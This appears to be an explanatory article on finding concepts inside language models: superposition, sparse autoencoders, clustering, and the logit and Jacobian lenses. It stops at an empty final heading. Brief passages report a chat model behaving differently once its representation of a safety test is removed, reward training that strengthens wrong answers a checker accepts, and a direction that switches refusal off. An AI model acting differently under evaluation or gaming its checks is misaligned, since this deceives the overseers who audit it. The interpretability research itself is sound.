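# Finding discrete concepts inside language models: scale, ambiguity and change under training

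## What is a concept inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People design the training procedure, and training determines the numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of it rests on the hope that a list of several thousand numbers can be broken down into a few things a person could name, such as "this noun is plural" or "this code has a bug". Researchers call these things concepts, though they don't all define the word the same way. How far a model's internals can be broken down like this is still unsettled.

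### One sentence on its way through a model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", an example from Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), becomes about five tokens. A rarer word would split into several. The cuts depend on the statistics of how characters occur together, not on meaning. Zheng and Shani (2026) point out in *Conceptizer* that no token vocabulary connects "safety" with "protection".

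The model looks up a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to it, so the activation after layer 10 is the starting list plus everything that layers 1 to 10 have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First an attention module adds information from other positions, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately and adds its output.

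The starting list at the word "table" holds little more than the identity of that token, a singular noun, but the next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys". Only attention moves information between positions, so some attention module has to carry the relevant information from "keys" to "table". After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the earlier steps have worked, "are" gets a higher probability than "is".

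Levine describes two experiments on the activation at "table". In the first, a researcher looks for a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that exceeds some threshold when the subject is plural and stays below it otherwise. Finding one shows that the researcher can read from the activation whether the subject is plural. In the second, the researcher looks for a list of numbers that, when added to the activation, raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". If this works, changing the activation in this way changes the model's output, which is much better evidence that the model uses the information.

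### Why single neurons rarely have one meaning

A neuron is one number in a layer's list, and the simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Altering it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons are usually less selective. Dreyer and colleagues studied ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and found one neuron that fired for both lipstick and wild boars. Another, described in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

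Some neurons respond to more than one concept only because of the choice of coordinates. If a model stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that line up with two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts. The concepts are still as separate as before, and rotating back recovers them exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a neuron's response to several concepts does not by itself mean that the model has mixed them together. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with them. There is more reason to expect this inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

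Whether a neuron represents one concept or several also depends on how finely concepts are divided. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks may seem to represent two concepts when it only responds to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores for polysemantic neurons to words with several senses. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, the two inputs shared a word form and did not show distinct concepts. The study chose these inputs for their ambiguity, so the share in ordinary text could well be lower.

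### Superposition, with numbers

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks store more concepts than an activation has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

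A plane has room for two perpendicular directions. A third has to lean, and three nearly perpendicular directions do not exist there: the best arrangement sets them 120 degrees apart, so that every pair overlaps by −½. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, make this concrete by storing three colours in two numbers:

- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−0.5, 0.87)
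- blue is (−0.5, −0.87)

Pure red at full strength is stored as (1, 0). Measuring its overlap with each direction gives 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. But a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue adds up to (0.33, 0), the same point as a dark red at one-third strength, so no method of reading can tell the two apart. This ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present together. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a few of the concepts a model can store are active at once.

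For any small overlap allowed between directions, the number of directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a classical result that Levine cites. In the space of activations with 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, because the typical overlap is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) relies on the same scaling to build artificial test data. Among a million random directions in this space, even the worst of the half-trillion pairs should overlap by only about 0.11, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

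The small overlaps still add up. Levine's example is five directions in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, reading one of them returns 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. In the 4,096-number case, twenty other concepts at strength 1 would typically disturb a reading by about 0.07. That error is probably small enough for a model to work well, but the error from several hundred at once probably isn't.

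All this shows that superposition is possible and has little downside, but Barez and colleagues still class its presence in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they also appear in small networks that have enough dimensions to give each concept its own. Under Shi and colleagues' stricter standard, the concepts' directions must overlap and some method must be able to recover each concept. Meeting this standard for more concepts than there are dimensions would establish superposition directly.

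### Four things researchers call a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because its meaning depends on the sentence it appears in. Their definition also includes units that have no human name, though most studies look for concepts that have one. Four more specific definitions are also in use.

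The most common definition treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. In a well-known example, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request and can be used to switch refusal on or off. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only or complete representation of refusal. Some other quantities seem to lie along curves, which no single direction captures.

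A concept can also be a cluster of activations. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) learn a fixed number of prototype vectors and assign each activation, after a light transformation, to the nearest one. Each concept consists of the average of the activations in a group and the tokens they came from, and a person infers its meaning from those tokens.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the text instead. They suppose that every passage is generated from hidden variables such as tense, plurality, sentiment and topic, each with a limited set of possible values. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's activation is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of those values, given the text so far. One assumption is that the text so far leaves almost no doubt about the values. This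 is a strong assumption in the middle of a sentence. For example, "She walked to the bank" leaves the kind of bank open.

Zheng and Shani define a concept as a set of words that can replace one another in a context without changing the meaning. Their vocabulary has 9,061 such sets, and number 1450 contains "safety", "protection" and "security". They built the sets from educational web pages, using language models to propose and judge the synonyms, and they use the sets as training targets. Words without a good substitute, such as "insulin", mostly get no synonyms. Zheng and Shani did not look inside a model to find these concepts, so the list describes English usage and does not show whether a given model represents set 1450 as a unit.

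All four definitions make concepts discrete, but they put the discreteness in different places.

| A concept is | What "discrete" commits it to | What can still vary by degree | "Plural" at the word "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a direction | There is a list of separate directions | How strongly each is present, with many present at once | A high reading along one direction |
| a cluster | Each activation belongs to exactly one group | Nothing, after the assignment | At most a trait shared by the members of the group |
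| a hidden variable | Each variable takes one of a limited set of values | The model's probability for each value | The variable "number" is very probably plural |
| a set of words | A word is in a set or outside it | How probable the words of a set are in a context | No entry, as plurality is not a set of synonyms |

These commitments affect what a researcher can find. In the same model, someone who counts clusters will report one concept at the word "table", while someone who counts directions may report dozens. Directions are the least discrete of the four. "Plural" may be present at strength 0.3, and the researcher has to choose a threshold to turn that into yes or no.

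### Training against an automatic check

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which they use mainly for mathematics and code. The model before this training is called the base model. During RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. A program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In GRPO, a widely used method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used to train the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1*, each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, those two score about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the passing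 answers more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that the method strengthens whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. The rewards also leave much about the answers unspecified. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version trained this way directly from its base model, was rewarded only for correct answers and a prescribed format, and its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

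### What a list of concepts would be good for

One use is auditing, or examining a model for problems that its answers do not reveal. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's activations during safety tests. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before, so an auditor who looked only at its original answers would have missed the problem. Another use is monitoring, which means watching for particular concepts while a model is in use.

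Editing goes further by deliberately changing a concept. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) replaced a model's representation of the name "Mike" with one tied to the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct total of 624 pages. They had first trained the directions to overlap less, because editing one concept also affects others whose directions overlap with it.

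Listing a model's concepts is difficult for three reasons. First, there are very many concepts, perhaps far more than an activation has dimensions, and researchers have no inventory to check their list against. Second, tokens and concepts do not match one to one, since a word can have several meanings, different words can share a meaning, and some concepts have no single word. Third, further training, including RLVR, may change the concepts, their associated words, or both, so a list made for one version of a model may not fit the next.

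## How are dictionaries of concepts learned from activations?

To find a model's concepts, researchers usually collect a large number of activations and train a second, much simpler program to describe each one using entries from a dictionary. The program learns the dictionary during training, and researchers don't specify the entries or their meanings in advance. The methods differ mainly in how many entries they allow per activation and in what they assume about how a model stores information.

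### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Many papers call these entries features, but this section uses the term latents because an entry may not match a concept.

A researcher first runs text through a finished language model and records the activation at one layer for every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, because a layer near the end should hold many concepts without yet specialising in predicting the next token. The researcher then trains a dictionary with many more entries, called latents, than the activation has numbers. For example, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations of 4,096 numbers from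 the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, of which an average of 128 could be active at once.

The SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list z with one number per latent. Its decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and b and c are offsets, all of which the SAE learns. Each row of E gives a weighted sum for one latent, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and these columns are the dictionary. In the basic version, training looks for the values that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

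loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything in it. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes the description shorter and easier to read but loses more of the activation.

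A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose that activations have three numbers and the dictionary has four directions:

- p = (1, 0, 0)
- q = (0, 1, 0)
- r = (0, 0, 1)
- s = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) equals 1.2p + 1.6q + 0.5r. It also equals 2s + 0.5r. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 3.3λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the second. Training also shapes the dictionary, and a direction like s is likely to appear only if that blend of p and q is common in the data.

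The shorter description could still be wrong. If the model had stored two separate concepts along p and q, and both were present, s would be an artifact of the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

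### Three ways to keep the description short

The encoder has to find the short description in a single pass. If it only measured the overlap of (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) with each direction, it would return 1.2 for p, 1.6 for q, 0.5 for r and 2.0 for s. The decoder would then add these up to (2.4, 3.2, 0.5), counting most of the activation twice. This is why E is separate from D. With the row (1, −0.75, 0) for p, the encoder returns 0 on this activation and still returns 1 when p is present alone. A similar row works for q.

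The L1 penalty pushes towards such solutions, but it also reduces the strengths below the values that give the best reconstruction, a bias called shrinkage. In the example with λ = 0.2, reducing the strengths from 2 and 0.5 to 1.9 and 0.4 adds 0.02 to the squared error but takes 0.04 off the penalty, which gives the lowest loss. Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by fixing which latents were active in a trained SAE and then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder had produced. Halving every latent and doubling every column of D would also lower the penalty without changing the output, so researchers usually fix the length of the columns at 1.

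Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the strengths, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. However, every activation gets the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as the most informative word in the text. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the total across a training batch, so the number can vary between activations.

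JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. Suppose p is present alone at strength 2. Its overlap with s then produces a false reading of 1.2 for s. An ordinary ReLU encoder could remove this by subtracting 1.5 from every reading of s, but that would also reduce the correct reading of 2.0 in the earlier example to 0.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 removes the false reading and leaves the correct one at 2.0.

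Thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, though. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalized the number of active latents, known as L0, instead of their total strength, and estimated the slope of the average loss from the readings that fell within a narrow window around each threshold. The width of that window also has to be set, and a poor choice makes the estimate noisy or biased.

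On three layers of the model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in reconstruction at the same number of active latents. People and language models rated randomly chosen latents from both about equally interpretable. Gao and colleagues had earlier found TopK the best overall in a comparison that included a different way of training thresholds. The choice between the two therefore probably matters less than the move away from L1, and both remain in use. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. As a result, many researchers no longer train their own.

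Whatever the rule, some latents die, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. In their largest SAE they reduced this to 7%, partly by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The SAE's reconstructions still left out a good deal. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with these reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

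### One entry per activation

A dictionary can reconstruct activations with low error and few active latents without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for every possible point. Methods that assign each activation to a single entry avoid this by keeping the number of entries small.

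Clustering is the oldest of these methods. Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. This requires comparing every pair of activations, which is about 125 billion pairs for 500,000 activations. K-means fixes the number of groups in advance, then alternates between assigning each activation to the group with the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its group.

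Yu and colleagues designed their prototype method, a form of vector quantisation, to keep computation manageable at this scale. They call the set of prototypes a codebook. A decoder is trained to reconstruct each activation from its assigned prototype alone. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a quarter of the squared distance between the transformed activation and its prototype. Each prototype moves towards the average of the activations assigned to it, and prototypes that go unused for too long are reset to activations the codebook fits badly.

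In their test with activations of 2,048 numbers each, hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations, needed 229 GB of ordinary memory for 200,000 and failed beyond that. For 500,000 activations, K-means took about 7 minutes and used 17.5 GB of graphics-card memory, while vector quantisation took about 9 minutes and used 2.5 GB. The figures for the two kinds of memory aren't strictly comparable, but hierarchical clustering's memory use clearly grows faster.

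The earlier example shows what a single assignment loses. With p, q, r and s as prototypes, the nearest one to (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) is s, at a squared distance of 1.25, followed by q at 2.05. The activation gets the label "s", which records neither the strength of 2 nor the presence of r. Moving the prototype to (1.2, 1.6, 0) would capture the strength, but activations with and without r would still get the same label. Telling them apart requires a separate prototype for each combination of concepts. Twenty concepts that can be present or absent independently would need about a million prototypes, whereas an SAE could represent them with twenty latents.

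This loss matters less when one property dominates. Yu and colleagues tested their method on sorting news by topic, judging film reviews and detecting toxic comments, using about 400 prototypes for each task. One prototype grouped the names of baseball players, and another grouped football clubs. They also compared the method with an SAE by removing a concept's direction from the activation behind the model's answer. Removing their concepts changed the model's confidence more than removing the SAE's did on all three tasks. But the comparison used only the strongest SAE latent for each token, and the main advantage of an SAE is that it can represent a token with several latents.

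Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* that the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so a dictionary for a single layer can't distinguish what the model has just computed from what it is passing along. Their method assigns an activation from a lower layer, such as layer 28 of Llama 2 7B, to a prototype and trains a decoder to predict the activation at a higher layer, such as layer 32. During training, the method chooses at random among the five nearest prototypes, with closer ones more likely, so that more of the codebook gets used. In the example, it would pick s about 59% of the time and q about 26%.

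The decoder also receives the lower-layer activations directly. This improves the prediction, but a good prediction then doesn't show that the prototypes hold the relevant information. The main evidence comes from removing the prototype's direction from a sentence's representation and checking whether a classifier still gets the right answer. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell to about 6%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give roughly 50%, so the removal must have reversed most answers, not just erased information. For Llama on news topics, accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

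### Deriving the method from a model of text

SAEs and clustering start from a guess about the form concepts take in activations, and researchers check afterwards whether the results make sense. Liu and colleagues try to derive that form instead. Their Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) builds on their theorem that activations are roughly weighted sums of the log-probabilities of concept values.

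The logarithms appear because a model exponentiates token scores to turn them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. If enough tokens have sufficiently different weights, these equations can be solved for the activation, so each of its numbers is a weighted sum of differences between token log-probabilities.

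The step from tokens to concepts assumes that the text so far nearly determines the value of every concept. It also assumes that any two possible next tokens imply almost the same probabilities for those values. Liu and colleagues consider the second assumption mild because a single token usually bears on only a few concepts. But "is" and "are" imply opposite values of grammatical number, so the assumption looks weakest for the sort of concept a researcher might want to extract.

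If the theorem holds, the usual sparsity penalty is in the wrong place. Suppose a model gives "plural" a probability of 0.98 and "singular" 0.02. Their logarithms are −0.02 and −3.9. In an SAE a value near zero means that a latent is absent, but here it means that the concept is almost certainly present. ConCA therefore drops the ReLU and applies the penalty after an approximate exponential has turned the values back into something like probabilities:

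loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · S(g(z))

Here g is an approximate exponential, used because a true exponential made training prone to numerical problems, S is a sparsity penalty such as L1, and α is the penalty's weight. Many values of z would fit the same activations, so ConCA needs sparsity to choose among them. SAEs depend on the same kind of assumption.

To test ConCA, Liu and colleagues used 27 pairs of texts that differ in one concept. They trained a linear classifier on each difference and measured how closely the best extracted component correlated with it. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The same theorem justifies using these classifiers as a reference, so the test probably favours ConCA somewhat. In a more neutral test, they trained classifiers on a handful of examples from each of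 113 datasets. ConCA often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Looking beyond a single token

An ordinary SAE trains on single activations in shuffled order, so its training doesn't connect a word with its neighbours. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this is why so many latents respond to features such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. A text about photosynthesis stays about plants from one token to the next, while its grammar changes constantly. Their method reserves a fifth of the latents for high-level content and adds a loss that makes these latents similar at adjacent tokens and different across unrelated texts. If the loss only rewarded similarity, the latents could satisfy it by never changing. Classifiers using the new latents identified a text's subject much better than classifiers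 using ordinary SAEs, and were little or no worse at identifying parts of speech.

The fixed one-fifth is arbitrary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns how long each latent tends to stay active. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the temporal version to follow reasoning-related latents during RLVR, because reasoning spans many tokens.

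Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, doubt that meaning always changes smoothly across a text, noting that latents for abstract properties often activate at scattered positions. They instead average the activations over each turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. Something present at strength 5 on one token in a hundred adds only 0.05 to the average, while a topic present at strength 1 on every token adds 1. The same conversations gave 1.58 million training examples, compared with 266 million for an SAE trained on individual tokens.

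In one of their test cases, a chatbot wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's top latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles. However, the averaged SAE loses nearly all the detail about individual words. On a scale where returning all zeros scores 1, its error was 0.097 on averages and 1.8 on single tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson's summary in *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. A language model judge preferred the averaged latents 77% of the time as a full description of a turn, but identified the right turn from them among ten candidates only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

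Wang and colleagues applied averaging to ordinary text. To estimate how common meaningful latents were in the whole dictionary, they drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and counted those whose strongest examples shared a meaning that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. These made up 34.8% of the sample with averaging and 17.2% without it.

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | What it returns |
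|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation is a sum of a few directions | Training on hundreds of millions of activations or more, for each layer | Several latents per token, each with a strength |
| Temporal SAE | High-level content changes slowly between tokens | About the same, with activations in pairs | Several latents per token, split into high-level and low-level |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Important properties of a turn show up across many of its tokens | Few training examples, though the language model still has to read every token | One set of latents for the whole turn |
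| Hierarchical clustering | Each activation belongs to one group | Memory that grows with the square of the number of activations | One group per token |
| Vector quantisation | Each activation belongs to one group | Minutes for 500,000 activations, with nearly constant memory | One prototype per token |
| Cross-layer quantisation | Each activation belongs to one group, which helps predict a later layer | Activations from two layers and a larger decoder | One prototype per token |
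| Concept Component Analysis | Text comes from hidden variables that the context nearly settles | Similar to an SAE | Estimated log-probabilities of concept values |

### How latents get names

None of these methods labels the concepts it finds. A latent is a position in a list and a direction, and someone has to work out what it responds to. With thousands of latents, researchers usually use a language model for this. They run a large collection of text through the original model, find the passages where each latent is strongest, and ask a second model what those passages have in common. Der and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude the top 25 examples for each latent, with the strengths marked. For prototypes, Yu and colleagues drew a word cloud of the 100 most frequent tokens in each group.

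The label is a guess, so the next step is to score it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the most common procedure, in which a language model is given only the label and a new text and predicts how strongly the latent will activate at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Bills and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the label is bad, that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that the model predicted poorly.

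A simpler test is to check whether a label fits whole passages. Wang and colleagues used four passages where the latent was active and four where it wasn't. The score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of active passages that fit the label and b is the share of inactive passages that don't. It is high only when both a and b are high.

The score depends heavily on which inactive passages are chosen. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit, found by Bills and colleagues, that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but got a good score with a label covering every use of "stop". This label would fit all four active passages. If the inactive passages are random, probably none of them contains "stop", and the label gets a perfect 1. If three of the four contain "stop" in some other phrase, b drops to 0.25 and the score to 0.4. Overly broad labels therefore score well when the inactive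 passages are random, and Feldhus and Kopf report that language models tend to write such labels. A label's wording also depends on the prompt and on which model writes it.

The strongest examples can also mislead because they show only the top of a latent's range. A latent may seem to represent a single concept in the 25 passages that activate it most strongly, but respond to many different things at lower strengths. Gao and colleagues looked at a random selection of the passages that activated a latent and found that a large fraction didn't yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

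## How can a model's activity be read out in words?

Someone has to study what activates a latent before naming it, and the name may be wrong. Other methods skip this step and translate an activation directly into tokens or sentences. The logit lens, an early example, needs no training because it reuses the model's own matrix for scoring possible next tokens.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

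Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for every token after its last layer. The logit lens computes the same scores from an earlier activation, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers, because most of the additions to the residual stream have already been made. It works less well in early layers, where most additions are still to come and the model may store a concept along a different direction from the one it uses at the end.

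Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic show the problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that one of their prompts is about Mars before it can answer "red". The logit lens returned "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth.

One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a separate map from each layer's activations to the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, skipping the step a researcher would want to see. In the first third of the layers, its advantage over the logit lens came from a constant it adds regardless of the input.

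The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures effects instead. Change the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, and the final activation changes at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is approximately linear, so a matrix describes it: each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. Mathematicians call this matrix a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

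J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

scores(h_ℓ) = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h is an activation, W is the model's scoring matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. Multiplying W by J_ℓ gives one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction in the space of activations at layer ℓ. The J-lens is therefore a dictionary of directions, each already labelled with a token. Apart from the rescaling, the score for "spider" is the dot product of the activation and the spider direction.

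Averaging over passages matters because the Jacobian for a single passage mostly reflects what the model does with a concept there. Suppose that a small push along one direction raises "Paris" by 1 in a passage about capitals, "French" by 1 in a passage about languages and "euro" by 1 in a passage about money, and raises "France" by 0.5 in all three. "France" ranks second in each passage but first in the average, with 0.5 against 0.33 for each of the other words. The direction is therefore named "France", because that is the word it generally makes the model more likely to say.

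In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why a tiny push works better than a fitted map. A fitted map learns what usually follows when an activation contains "basketball", including conclusions that later layers have not yet reached. A tiny push is too small to trigger that later processing. Nanda adds that most of the measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Yan, Ding and colleagues reach a related view mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026). They describe the J-lens as an average forecast that mixes predictions about the next few tokens with a sparse set of concepts, and they found that separating the two brought out the correct intermediate concepts more often.

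In Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens returned mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the upcoming token in the last few. In the layers between, it often returned words that were in neither the prompt nor the output. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout during the copying moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". In a plain-language summary, Anthropic gives the example of "ERROR" appearing when the model reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned.

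### Swapping concepts and suppressing them

A concept can appear in a readout without affecting the answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues took two concepts, measured how much of each one's J-lens direction an activation contained, corrected for the overlap between the directions, and swapped the amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. The model normally continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after the swap it continued with "6".

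On 50 such two-step questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate concept probably does come before the answer, because swapping it took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the swap worked only because the spider direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at about the same depth.

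The same swap should also work for any question about the concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely appeared in the J-lens before the swap. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

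Swapping J-lens directions changed only some uses of a concept. When researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model therefore has at least two ways of using the same fact, and the J-lens directions matter for only one of them.

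In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply blocking the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely fell on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. On translation, summaries and sonnets, it fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the removed concepts.

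J-lens directions account for little of the model's activity. The researchers rebuilt each activation from these directions, stopping when another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers this typically took about 25 directions, which together explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. The researchers use the term J-space for the set of activations that a few J-lens directions can build. About 90% or more of the variation lies outside the J-space. Most SAE latents also lie outside it, and those outside it tend to concern syntax and bookkeeping.

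The J-space part of a concept's direction was small but had a large effect on the model's output. The researchers computed a direction for each of many concepts without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 others. Only 6–7% of the variance of these directions lay in the J-space. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped in a different one. Swapping only the J-space part, rescaled to equal size, put the new item in the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The gap was narrower for silent steps in reasoning, at 61% against 28%, but the remainder's 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

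### Criticism, replication and the J++ lens

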